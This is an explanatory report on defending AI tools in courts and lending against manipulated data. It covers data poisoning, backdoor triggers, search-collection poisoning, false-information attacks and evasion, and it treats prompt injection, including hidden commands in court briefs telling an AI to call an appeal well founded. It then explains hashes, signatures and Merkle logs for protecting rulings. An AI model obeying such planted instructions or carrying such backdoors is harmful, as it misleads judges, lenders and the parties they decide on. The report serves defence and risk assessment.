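# Securing AI systems used in finance and law against manipulated data, including altered rulings

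## What these systems do and where they can be attacked

Banks, brokers, lenders, law firms and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise filings, find precedents, score borrowers, flag fraud, give financial advice and trade. Nearly all of these systems rely on data that someone else supplies, such as a litigant's brief, a borrower's payslips, a news agency's feed or a judgment copied from another court's website. Anyone who can change that data can often change what the system decides without breaking into it. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out its vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

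These systems mostly use two kinds of model. A predictive model takes a set of values and returns a score or a category, such as the probability that a loan will default. A language model takes text and produces text, such as a summary or a draft judgment. An attacker can reach a predictive model only through the input fields its designers chose, but a language model processes any text it receives and cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from anyone else's.

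Much of law, and some of finance, also depends on rulings. A ruling is a recorded decision that later decisions rely on, such as a court judgment, a tax or regulatory decision, or a Shariah board's opinion on whether a financial product complies with Islamic law. An altered ruling can do harm well beyond the first case where it appears, because others keep citing it.

### The systems in use in 2026

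AI tools in courts mostly summarise, sort and draft documents. At Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, a system called Logos lets judges produce case reports and draft decisions (Bonin, 2026, *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*). A 2025 inventory by TRT14, one of Brazil's regional labour courts, lists 26 AI projects in the country's labour courts, 14 of them generative. Their main purposes include appeals, conciliation and draft decisions.

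Judges in England and Wales have a commercial Microsoft language model on their computers, the Law Gazette reported, and official guidance mentions summarising large bodies of text as a possible use. The Judicial Office bought 300 licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant for senior judges in July 2025, according to a minister's parliamentary answer (Sackman, 2025, *Courts: Artificial Intelligence*). Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AI should support judicial decisions and never replace them. That is a real safeguard, but if a judge reads a summary first, the software's output has already determined what the judge looks at.

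To answer a question, a legal research assistant searches a store of documents, called the search collection, for passages that resemble the question, then passes them to a language model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. India is piloting such an assistant for judges, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant, which a government computing agency built (IANS, *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*, 2026). Britain's Ministry of Justice plans to try AI in the Crown Court for legal research, analysing case material and spotting cases that are ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*, 2026).

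Tools that check products against Shariah rulings can use the same design. A bank describes a proposed product, the software fetches the board opinions that seem to apply, and the model compares the contract's terms with the conditions in those opinions. Errors in the stored opinions can therefore make the answer wrong.

Credit and fraud models are older and mostly predictive. A credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and a fraud model scores how closely each payment or application resembles past fraud. Automated advisers turn a customer's goals and finances into suggestions about what to buy. Trading systems turn prices and news into orders. Some newer systems are agents, which are language models that can use tools to take actions such as placing orders, moving money or editing records.

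In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), 62 percent of respondents said their organisation used AI agents, though the survey counted simple task bots as agents. Among the organisations with agents, 41 percent used them for fraud detection and money-laundering checks, 38 percent for personalised advice and marketing, 22 percent for credit underwriting and risk analysis, and 20 percent for trading and investment management. Humans made all the decisions at 7 percent of these organisations and actively oversaw the agents at another 55 percent. A third let agents act alone in low-risk situations, and 5 percent let them take critical actions alone.

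### One filing in a court summariser

Consider a company that appeals against a judgment. Its lawyer files a forty-page brief with exhibits. Training material from TRT4, the labour court for Rio Grande do Sul, describes AI support for drafting decisions that works from the filings and from structured case data, through a tool named Galileu. Details differ between courts, but a fairly full-featured summariser would handle the brief in roughly this way:

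1. The filing system stores the documents, and software extracts their text. This is the uploaded document, and the litigant controls every word of it.
2. The software adds data from the court's register: the parties, the dates, the type of claim, any earlier orders. Clerks and other court systems write this data.
3. It searches a collection of rulings for passages close to the brief's arguments. Those rulings may come from the court's own archive, a commercial publisher or public websites.
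4. It joins everything into one long text: the court's instructions, a template for the report, the case data, the fetched passages and the brief.
5. The model writes a summary and perhaps a draft decision. An outside company usually trained this model, on data that the court has never seen.
6. A clerk or judge edits the result. The system saves it, and may keep notes that it will load again when the case returns. Those notes are its memory.

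Tools can also bring in data. If the model can look up a docket or open a link while it works, the result goes into the same long text as everything else. Templates are another way in, and they are easy to overlook. A course outline from TRT4 (2025) covers the creation of text templates in Pangea, a companion tool, together with Galileu's database. A template that one employee edits may shape the drafts of many others.

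Most of the problems start at the fourth step, where the system joins untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection by this joining. Once combined, the court's instruction to summarise and a litigant's sentence about how to summarise are the same kind of input.

### One application in a lending system

A lending system takes in fewer long documents and more live data. An applicant fills in a form and uploads payslips and bank statements. Software reads the figures off the documents, while live feeds supply a credit bureau report, recent account activity and perhaps a property valuation. A fraud model scores the application. If the application passes, a credit model uses the figures to estimate the probability of default, and ordinary software compares that probability with a cut-off.

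If the cut-off is 5 percent and an honest application would score 5.4, the applicant can get under it by slightly changing one or two inputs. People near the cut-off therefore have the strongest reason to alter their data and need to change it the least.

Many lenders now add a language model. It summarises the file for the human underwriter, looks up the lender's policy in a searchable collection, and reads notes from earlier contact with the customer. If given tools, it can also order another report, update the customer's record or send an approved loan for payment. The system used to take a few numbers from the uploaded documents, but now it also takes in their free text.

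Months later, the lender records which loans went bad and which payments turned out to be fraudulent, then retrains its models on those records, so data the models once took as input becomes training data. A post that the training firm QA sponsored on the site of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, describes how a criminal might slip fraudulent transactions into the retraining data as legitimate ones until the model learns to pass them. The post presents this as easy to imagine and names no bank where it happened, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence of how often criminals use it.

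### Why integrity matters more here than uptime

Data has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority. This is separate from whether the data is secret or available when needed. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same distinction to models. In an availability breakdown, users cannot get timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the system works, but its output serves the attacker's aim.

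Manipulated output is harder to notice than an outage, and its effects can be harder to reverse. If a court's summarising tool goes down, clerks read the briefs themselves and hearings slip by a few days, but nothing false enters the record. A summary that omits the one paragraph that defeats an appeal still looks competent, so the judge may rely on it in a ruling that other courts then follow. In lending, the money has usually gone by the time the lender discovers a forged income. Undoing the damage also means working out which decisions relied on the bad data, which often takes the longest.

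An outage can cost more than a wrong answer for a trading firm that cannot close its positions in a falling market, or a bank that cannot make payments. But a firm can see an outage and rehearse its response, while it may not realize it needs to respond to a plausible falsehood.

Data can keep its integrity, in the narrow sense that nobody has altered it in storage, and still lead to a corrupt decision. For example, a borrower who is authorized to upload documents can submit a forged payslip, and nobody needs to tamper with the file afterwards. Digital signatures and access logs protect a stored ruling from alteration, but they don't protect the system from a document that was false when it arrived.

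### Five ways to change the answer

Data poisoning means planting or altering data that a model trains on so that the model behaves wrongly. The retrained fraud model is one example. A backdoor is a fault planted in this way that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For example, a contract-review model might behave normally except that it rates every contract containing a certain rare phrase as low risk. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

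Collection poisoning means planting or altering documents in the search collection, which changes answers without retraining the model. For example, a Shariah board may allow a bank to buy goods and resell them to a customer at a mark-up, provided the bank owns the goods first. If an attacker replaces the stored opinion with a copy that omits this condition, the checking tool passes products that the board would have rejected and cites the board's opinion as support. RAG is popular because an organisation can update the information a system uses by changing a document, but an attacker can alter that information in the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance says the databases behind these collections often lack the audit features of older data platforms, which makes it harder to find out who changed what.

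Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A brief might contain an instruction, invisible on the printed page, for any AI system to describe the appeal as well founded. This has already happened in Brazilian courts, as Bonin (2026) reported in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. An early taxonomy for the finance sector, FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), separates direct injection, which the user types, from indirect injection, which sits in outside material the system fetches. It also has a category for injections stored in the system's own database, where one planted text can affect many later requests.

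A false-information attack feeds the system a fabricated claim that contains no instructions but that the system accepts as evidence. For example, a fake press release announces a takeover, and a trading agent buys the target's shares. Some papers call this information injection, which is easily confused with prompt injection. A filter that looks for commands can, at least in principle, catch a prompt injection, but not a false press release, which reads just like a true one and can be exposed only by checking the claim against another source.

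Evasion means shaping an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. For example, a fraudster might split one large transfer into several that each look ordinary. Attackers rarely need inside knowledge for this. Vassilev and colleagues describe "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker sees only what the model returns, as the most practical kind, because they use the same interface as any customer. In lending, the line between evasion and legitimate behavior is unclear. A borrower who pays off a credit card the week before applying is also shaping an input, but most lenders would consider that responsible.

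These five cover the routes by which outside data changes a decision, though finer divisions exist, including a taxonomy with seventeen subtypes for financial AI alone. One document can carry more than one of them. For example, a forged bank statement with a hidden command is both a false-information attack and a prompt injection, and removing the command leaves the forgery.

| Attack | Where it enters | Access the attacker needs | What changes | Who might do it |
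|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | A way to add or alter training examples, sometimes their labels as well | The model, until someone retrains it on clean data | Insider, state, organised borrowers |
| Backdoor | Training data or code, then a later input | Influence over training, plus an input that carries the trigger | Only the outputs for inputs with the trigger | Insider, state |
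| Collection poisoning | Search collection | Permission to edit the collection, or a way to publish in a source it copies | Every answer that draws on the planted passage | Litigant, insider, state |
| Prompt injection | Uploaded document, web page, memory, tool result | A way to submit or publish text that the model will process | What the model does with the request, including its use of tools | Litigant, borrower, market manipulator |
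| False-information attack | Live feed, uploaded document, search collection | A way to publish or submit a believable claim | The facts behind the decision | Market manipulator, borrower, litigant, state |
| Evasion | Input to a predictive model | Control of one's own input; repeated attempts help | The score for that input | Borrower, market manipulator |

The likely attackers differ so much between rows because their access differs, as the access column shows. Litigants and borrowers need no hacking skill, because submitting documents is their normal role. They also have a motive in one particular case, and their names are usually on the file. An insider has better access and can harm many cases. A state can take its time and may want something other than money, such as a lasting change in how courts read a treaty or a sanctions rule.

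### Ranking the weak points of one system

No organisation can defend every entry point equally well. NIST treats risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on how the system is used. One workable way to assess risk for a single system is to score each entry point from 1 to 4 on ease of access and on size of harm, then multiply the two scores.

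For ease, 1 means that the attacker needs rare skill or resources, 2 that the attacker needs a staff or supplier account, 3 that an outsider can reach the point indirectly, and 4 that any member of the public can reach it in the ordinary course of business. For harm, 1 means an error that the next reader would correct, 2 a wrong outcome in one case, 3 wrong outcomes in many cases, and 4 wrong outcomes in many cases that also become rulings for others to follow. The scores below illustrate how the court summariser might rate, and a real court would argue about several of them.

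| Entry point | Ease | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings copied into the collection from outside websites | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The court's own archive of rulings | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Uploaded briefs and exhibits | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Text templates | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Saved notes and earlier summaries | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Training data of the outside company's model | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The outside websites rank first, even though uploaded briefs are the easiest way in, because one bad ruling can reach many cases. The court could cheaply remove this top-ranked risk by no longer copying from websites it does not control. The 2025 breach of US federal court records is a reason not to lower the score of 2 for the court's own archive.

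The scores only order the list, and multiplication can put an unlikely disaster near the bottom, so anything with a harm of 4 is worth examining whatever its product. Tools need separate thought because they raise the harm of every other line. If the summariser has permission to write to the case register, a malicious brief might alter records in other cases. Its harm would then rise from 2 to 3 or 4, while the brief would be just as easy to file. The scores therefore go out of date whenever someone connects the system to something new.

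### How common incidents are

The ranking is based on ease of access rather than frequency because there are few good figures on frequency. The most direct recent attempt to measure it in finance is the Cloud Security Alliance survey, in which 20 percent of respondents reported AI-related security incidents or breaches and another 21 percent were unsure whether any had occurred.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security practice, ran the survey online from 15 January to 1 March 2026. It collected 340 responses from people who work in cloud computing, AI, security, compliance and risk at financial organisations around the world. According to its press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), the Alliance recruited them through its own members, a working group, partner organisations and industry events. These people already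 care about security. Banks and credit unions made up 37 percent of the sample and fintech firms 19 percent, and the rest included some cloud providers and regulators. Anjuna, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned the survey, according to the survey's page on the Alliance's website. The company stands to gain from a finding that firms lack control over their AI agents. The Alliance advises readers to treat the results as directional rather than precise.

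A larger problem is that nearly a third of respondents skipped the incident question, leaving roughly 230 answers. If the percentages are shares of those answers, about 46 people reported an incident. The true share among all 340 respondents would be about 14 percent if nobody who was unsure or skipped the question had an incident, and about 60 percent if all of them did. The Alliance suggests that rules on reporting incidents may have kept some people from answering, which would mean the true share is higher, but people with nothing to report also skip questions.

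The 20 percent figure also doesn't measure manipulated data. An "AI-related incident" can be an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot, which is a leak with no attacker. One security chief described such a case to the Alliance. Respondents also worried more about leaks than about manipulated data. When asked for their three greatest AI security risks, 61 percent named the leakage of sensitive data, 19 percent prompt injection or similar attacks that cause harmful actions, and 10 percent data poisoning. Because each respondent had only three choices, the low score for poisoning means that other worries came first. Poisoning may also score low because it is harder to notice. A customer list on the open internet tends to get reported, while a loan approved because of a doctored document looks like any other loan until it defaults.

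## Keeping stored rulings from being altered

An attacker can try to change a legal AI system's answers by altering a ruling already in the archive. This usually requires a staff account or a way into the server, which is more access than filing a brief takes, but the altered ruling carries the court's name and any later search can return it. Cryptography makes such changes easy to detect if someone made a record of the rulings before the attack and someone checks the archive against it.

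### How a changed ruling reaches an AI system

The most obvious target is the text of a ruling. Suppose a tax tribunal decided that an exemption does not cover leased equipment. If an attacker removes the "not", a tax adviser whose AI research assistant retrieves the ruling will read that the exemption applies, with a citation to a real case.

Legal databases also hold data about each ruling, such as its date, the court that issued it and whether a higher court has overruled it. Search software often filters or ranks by these fields before the language model receives any text. An attacker who clears an "overruled" flag makes an overruled precedent appear valid without changing the judgment's text. Setting the flag on a valid precedent can remove it from the results. A false date may have a similar effect if the software gives priority to the later of two conflicting decisions.

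The copies derived from a ruling also need protection, because most AI systems answer questions from them rather than from the official file. The software extracts the text in advance, cuts it into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and stores the results in a search index. It may also store a summary. Someone who edits the index changes the answers while the official PDF stays intact, so a clerk who checks the PDF will find nothing wrong. And if the official text was wrong when the software copied it, the copy stays wrong after the court corrects the original.

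Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an altered ruling changed an AI system's output. The evidence that attackers can reach court archives is stronger. Attackers have deleted huge numbers of court decisions in Russia and spent years inside the US federal courts' filing system, where one unnamed source says they altered records.

### The 2025 breach of the US federal courts

US federal courts keep their files in CM/ECF (Case Management/Electronic Case Files). Lawyers file documents there, and clerks record what happens in each case. Each case has a docket, which lists its filings, hearings and orders. The public reads the files through a companion service, PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records). The system holds 65 million cases and 1.7 billion docket entries across more than 200 courts, according to judiciary figures reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

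The judiciary has confirmed fairly little. On 7 August 2025, it acknowledged "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" on its case management system and said that courts were restricting access to sensitive documents, in U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025). The statement does not cover who the attackers were, what they took or whether they altered anything. Judge Michael Scudder, who chairs the federal courts' technology committee, later confirmed that the attackers got in when he referred on the record to "the cyber breaches that we experienced last summer", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026).

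The claim that dockets were altered comes from Politico, which broke the story on 6 August 2025 using two anonymous sources. According to CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System*, one anonymous source told Politico that the breach had left about a dozen dockets illegally altered. Others then repeated the claim in stronger terms without adding a second source. Breached.company's *Russia-Linked Cyberattack Exposes Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Court Systems* changes "about a dozen" to "at least a dozen", states the alteration as fact, and places the dockets in at least one particular district.

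Other unnamed sources described theft. Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) cites two people familiar with the matter and a report on the breach, part of which its journalists saw. According to that report, the attackers used stolen credentials and a weakness in an outdated server, had access for several years and searched specifically for sealed records. The two people said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group, which the report did not name. The article does not mention altered dockets. Neither does US Senator Wyden's letter of 25 August to the Chief Justice (Wyden, 2025), which accuses the judiciary of negligence and a cover-up. Tampering would have strengthened his case considerably, so its absence from a long and angry letter is evidence against the claim that dockets were altered, but the evidence is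 weak because he may not have known about any tampering or been free to mention it.

It's also possible that nobody knows whether records were altered. Leiserson (2025), in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*, suggests that court officials may have kept the system running after an earlier breach in 2020 because they weighed a limited loss of secrecy against shutting down the courts' daily work. He thinks that calculation changes if the attackers might also interfere with the records, and he doubts that defenders could easily detect such changes, given how deeply the hackers had penetrated the system. We can fairly conclude only that alteration was feasible and that one person says it happened.

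Even if the source is right, a docket is separate from the ruling. It records that the ruling exists, when the court issued it and whether anyone has appealed. An AI tool that reads dockets to check whether a judgment still stands would pass on any false entry.

After a breach, organisations mostly say whether data was stolen. In October 2026, an attack knocked out the service that sends notices for all US bankruptcy courts. BAE Systems, the contractor that runs the service, said that nobody had extracted data, according to *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion* (Greig, 2026). That would still be true if someone had changed the wording of a notice. Courts that rely on software to read their records need to check separately whether any records were altered, and they can do so only if they prepared in advance.

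### The lost Russian archive

Russia's courts suffered cruder damage on 7 October 2024, when attackers hit Pravosudiye ("justice"), the case management and filing system that most Russian courts use. BO Team, a pro-Ukrainian hacking group, claimed responsibility. The attack immediately took down court websites, internal communications and email, according to The Record's *Russian court websites down after breach claimed by pro-Ukraine hackers*.

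Russia's state auditor, the Audit Chamber, later reported that the system had lost nearly 89 million files, about a third of a database meant to hold every Russian court decision, according to Antoniuk in *Attack claimed by pro-Ukraine hackers reportedly erases a third of Russian court*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024 destroys third of* quotes the auditors directly on the deletion. This claim is more credible than many wartime claims about cyberattacks because it comes from the victim's own government, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the other side's success.

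The auditors also found that the system kept all its data and copies in a single data centre, and that its websites last had an outside security check in 2015. Russian media said the missing decisions should still be on the websites of individual courts, though compiling them into one archive again could be hard. Unless someone kept a record of what the lost files contained, the people rebuilding the archive cannot tell whether a local copy matches the original.

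Deleting rulings can mislead an AI system as well as leave it with less information. If the missing third includes the decision that overruled a precedent, a search returns only the precedent, and nothing in the results shows that it was overruled.

### Hashes, and a worked example

The basic tool for detecting changes is a cryptographic hash, a short value that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one comma produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash. A court can therefore hash each ruling on the day of issue, keep the hashes somewhere safe, and later hash the stored files again to check that the values match.

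If an attacker has altered twelve rulings in an archive of one million, an auditor who compares 10,000 randomly chosen rulings with the paper originals has only about an 11 percent chance of finding any of the twelve. The sample covers 1 percent of the archive, so each altered ruling has a 99 percent chance of escaping it, and the chance that all twelve escape is about 0.99^12, or 0.886. To raise the chance of finding at least one to 95 percent, the auditor would have to check about 221,000 rulings, and would probably still miss most of the twelve.

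Comparing every hash with a trusted list finds all twelve. The list takes up only 32 megabytes, and if the average ruling is 100 kilobytes, an ordinary server can read and hash the whole 100-gigabyte archive in well under an hour.

Sampling is even less effective at the scale of CM/ECF. If attackers altered twelve dockets among 65 million cases, a random check of 10,000 would have roughly a 0.2 percent chance of finding any of them.

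This protection works only if the list of hashes can be trusted. If the list sits on the same server as the rulings, an attacker can alter a ruling and then update its hash. If a court makes its first list after the attack, the list records the altered text as correct. The second problem is serious for the US courts, because an attacker with years of access may have got in before anyone thought of making a list. For older records, a court would have to compare its files with copies outside its control, such as those held by commercial law publishers or RECAP, a public archive of documents that PACER users have downloaded and shared.

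Hashes also raise false alarms. If a clerk opens a PDF and saves it again, the hash can change even if the words stay the same. One remedy is to keep two hashes for each ruling, one of the file and one of the plain text after software has standardised the spacing and removed page numbers. The words have changed if the text hash no longer matches, whereas a mismatch in the file hash alone usually comes from routine handling, such as re-saving.

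### Signatures and timestamps

A hash list only helps people who can get a genuine copy of it. A digital signature comes with the document instead. The court's software hashes the ruling and transforms the hash with a private key that only the court holds. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The reader also needs assurance that the public key belongs to the court, normally from a certificate issued by an organisation that has checked this.

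A valid signature shows where a text came from, not whether it is right, and it stays valid after a higher court overturns the decision.

Signatures alone don't stop an attacker from replacing a ruling with an older version. Suppose a court issues a judgment, discovers that it misstated a damages figure, and issues a corrected version. Both versions have valid signatures, so an attacker can put the first one back without a signing key, and software that checks only signatures will accept it.

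Stolen keys are worse, since they let an attacker sign anything. Courts can prevent the private key from being copied by keeping it in a hardware device that never releases it, but an intruder who controls the server may still be able to send the device documents to sign. Checking each day that the number of signatures the device has made equals the number of documents the court issued can help detect this.

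Trusted timestamps limit the damage from a stolen key. The court sends a ruling's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The service never receives the ruling itself. The timestamp is evidence that the ruling existed by that time. A thief who steals the key in June can forge a ruling and type a March date into it, but cannot obtain a March timestamp. Once the court discovers the theft, it can reject everything without a timestamp from before June and keep relying on the rest. Timestamps also help with old rulings. Lawyers cite judgments that are decades old, while a certificate may last only a few years, and a timestamp shows that the court signed while its certificate was still valid. Someone has to renew the timestamps before their cryptography becomes outdated, which archive staff can easily forget.

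### Logs built as Merkle trees

To catch old versions and deletions, a checker needs a record of the whole archive and its history. An append-only log provides one. The court adds an entry for each ruling and each later change, and never edits or removes an earlier entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets outsiders verify that the court has kept to this rule without having to download everything. The construction is simple:

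1. Hash every entry in the log.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Do the same with the results, again and again, until a single hash remains. This is called the root.

A Merkle tree hashes each ruling, then combines the hashes in pairs, round after round, until a single hash called the root remains. A million rulings take 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of hashes. The root depends on every ruling, so changing any ruling changes the root. The court signs and publishes the 32-byte root each day.

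A legal research tool can then check a single ruling. It hashes the ruling's entry and requests from the court the hash paired with it in the first round, the hash paired with that result in the second round, and so on to the top. The court sends 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in all. The tool combines these with its own hash in order and compares the result with the published root. If the two match, the ruling it holds is the one in the log. Another short list of hashes, called a consistency proof, shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

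Merkle trees also make damage quick to locate. Suppose a law library keeps its own copy of the tree, and the court rebuilds its tree from the files now in storage. If twelve rulings have been altered, the roots differ. The two institutions then compare the two hashes just below the root, follow only the branches whose hashes differ, and find all twelve rulings after fewer than 500 comparisons. The court still has to hash the million files to rebuild its tree, so the method reduces only the amount of data the two institutions exchange.

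A dishonest or compromised log operator can show one root to the public and another to a chosen victim. To detect this, several outside bodies can record each root and compare their copies. A court could print the root in an official gazette, or ask a bar association and a university library to store it. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type, called Certificate Transparency logs, to expose fraudulent website certificates.

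The table shows what each method detects if someone actually runs the check.

| What the attacker does | Separate hash list | Signature on each ruling | Append-only log with published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the text | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Puts back an old, signed version | Detects it if the list is current | Misses it | Detects it if the tool looks up the latest entry |
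| Deletes a ruling | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Clears an "overruled" flag | Only if the hash covers the flag | Only if the signature covers the flag | Only if each change of status has an entry |
| Signs a false ruling with a stolen key | Detects it if the attacker can't reach the list | Misses it | Shows a new entry that someone must recognise as false |
| Edits the search index or a summary | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

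### Backups and second approvals

None of these methods can restore a ruling, so a court also needs a clean copy. The Russian case shows the risk of keeping copies in the same building as the originals. At least one backup should be kept in another place, under different administrators and passwords, on storage where old data can't be overwritten.

A court can restore an altered ruling from backup only if it detects the change before the last unaltered copy is deleted. If a system copies the archive every night and keeps each copy for ninety days, then ninety days after an undetected change every backup contains the altered ruling. Attackers stayed in the US system for years, so a court needs to keep at least some old versions permanently. It should also check the hashes whenever it makes or restores a backup.

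Requiring two-person approval can stop an improper change before it takes effect. One employee proposes a change to a stored ruling, the software displays the old and new wording side by side, and a second employee approves or rejects it. An attacker then can't alter a ruling with just one bribed clerk or stolen password. The safeguard can still fail if two insiders collude or, probably more often, if the second employee approves everything without looking.

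Approval screens also don't stop an intruder who edits the database directly. The stolen credentials and vulnerable server that Bloomberg News described could have allowed this. To keep such edits from being published, each approver should sign the change with a key on a personal hardware device, and the publishing software should refuse any version that lacks both signatures. Ordinary software enforces this hard limit, so neither a persuasive email nor a language model can override it.

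The US courts have been slow to adopt more basic controls. Wyden complained that each of the 94 district courts and 12 courts of appeals can choose its own security practices because the judiciary has no binding minimum standard. Federal agencies have had to use multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, since 2015. The judiciary planned to require it for CM/ECF by the end of 2025, but Wyden says its version still does not resist phishing.

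The federal judiciary is replacing CM/ECF two to three years earlier than planned. Bloomberg Government reported that six district courts would begin testing parts of the new system in 2026. According to U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026), courts will start moving documents into secure cloud storage this year and district courts will receive the new system through 2027, at an estimated cost of $700 million to $800 million. The announcement describes better security in general terms and does not mention hashes or signatures.

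The U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senators Kennedy and Wyden introduced in June, lists thirteen requirements for a new federal system, including bulk access, permanent links and a machine-readable citation for every decision, but it does not list authentication of individual documents. Bulk access would still help a good deal because it would let libraries and publishers keep complete outside copies, which are needed to detect a change that the court itself has missed.

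### Who authenticates legal texts today

Official publishers have used digital signatures for years, though more for legislation than for rulings. The US Government Publishing Office signs many of the PDF files on its govinfo website and supplies SHA-256 hashes for its documents. The electronic edition of the European Union's Official Journal has been the authentic version since July 2013 and carries an electronic signature.

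The main US law on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved it in 2011, and about twenty states have enacted it. When a state officially publishes legal material in electronic form, the Act requires the publisher to give users a way to check that their copy matches the official one. The publisher must also back up the material, preserve it and keep it available to the public. An authenticated copy is legally presumed accurate, so anyone who disputes it must prove it wrong. States may choose which technology to use, such as signatures or hashes.

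The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act is of limited use for protecting precedents because each state decides whether to include court decisions. California's version covers the state constitution, statutes and codes but leaves out judicial opinions. Arkansas took a different route in 2009, when its Supreme Court made the electronic versions of appellate opinions official and had the files digitally signed.

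In England and Wales, the National Archives publishes judgments on a site called Find Case Law and includes a hash of each judgment's text in its data feed. A research tool can use the hash to detect whether a judgment has changed since the tool last copied it. Because the hash comes from the same source as the judgment, it offers little protection if an attacker controls the site.

Estonia's court system comes closest to having a Merkle log. The government lists the digital court system and the State Gazette among the registers it protects with KSI, a timestamping service built on hash trees.

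A signature helps only if the AI system checks it. Software that builds a search collection usually extracts the text from the signed PDF and discards the signature. The system should verify the signature before extraction and store the result with the text.

### Telling an official text from an unofficial one

Two copies of a text can be identical even though only one has legal force. This can happen in Malaysia, for example, with fatwas, which are rulings on points of Islamic law issued by a committee in each state. Ab Razak, Nasrul and Abbas (2026), in *Towards a Sharīʿah-Compliant Framework for AI-Supported Fatwa in Malaysian Hajj Management*, explain that a fatwa binds people in a state only after the state's ruler has consented and the government has published it in the official gazette. Resolutions of the national council are advisory unless a state adopts them, and the state's position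 prevails if the two conflict.

The wording of a fatwa alone cannot show whether it is binding, and neither can the website it came from, because official portals publish gazetted and non-gazetted opinions together. Ab Razak and colleagues add that the accompanying data is inconsistent between states and that some texts appear late, so a search tool can return an outdated or inapplicable ruling even without an attacker.

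Three scholars propose an assistant for pilgrims that would attach an authority tag to every answer, stating, for example, that the ruling is binding in Selangor as gazetted on a given date. The assistant would quote the original text before summarising it and would label national resolutions as non-binding. The scholars have not built or tested it.

A tag like this would also give an attacker something to forge. Changing "advisory" to "gazetted" takes one edit and leaves the text and its hash untouched. The tag is worth having only if software can check it against the gazette:

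1. Read the state, the gazette reference and the date from the tag.
2. Fetch that notice from the state's gazette, by a route that doesn't pass through the search collection.
3. Compare the notice with the stored text, word for word.
4. Look for a later notice that amends or revokes it.
5. Confirm that the user's question concerns that state.

If any step fails, the assistant should present the text as advisory or refer the question to a person. The same procedure suits other rulings that have an official place of publication. A Malaysian bank, for example, would mainly need to change the issuer in the tag, because the central bank's Shariah Advisory Council issues the rulings on Islamic finance there.

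### Corrections, sealing and expungement

An archive that nobody could change would be unlawful in many countries. Judges correct clerical errors, courts seal files to protect witnesses, and some people are entitled to have old convictions expunged (removed from the record). The defences have to allow these changes and block unauthorised ones.

When a court corrects a ruling, it keeps the old version, adds the corrected one under a separate signature, and records in the log who ordered the correction and when. An AI tool should use the latest version by default, though it may need the earlier one to explain why a decision made before the correction quoted a different figure.

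Sealed documents are harder to manage. After the 2025 breach, some courts moved them onto paper and left a one-page notice in PACER saying that the document was no longer available there. According to Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025), the notices sometimes stayed up after judges had unsealed the files. When a reporter contacted clerks in a dozen districts about such documents, half replaced the notice with the real filing and the rest did not reply.

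A hash check flags each notice that replaces a sealed filing as a document whose content has changed completely. Staff who get thousands of these harmless alarms will soon ignore them all, including any caused by an attacker's change. An AI tool that copies the notice as though it were the filing may also report that the case contains nothing relevant. Both problems shrink if the court signs a short record for every sealing and unsealing. The checker can then match each change to an order, raise an alarm only for changes without one, and tell users that a document exists but is sealed.

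Expungement conflicts more directly with a log whose entries can't be deleted. Storing only hashes in the log helps, since nobody can turn a hash back into a judgment, but someone could still guess what a record says. Many criminal records follow a template, so an employer could fill in a name and a likely offence, hash the result and see whether it appears in the log. To prevent this, the court adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and keeps the number with the record. When a judge orders expungement, the court destroys both. The hash stays in the log and the tree still works, but the entry no longer reveals anything. Case numbers and names must stay out of the log because they would remain readable after expungement.

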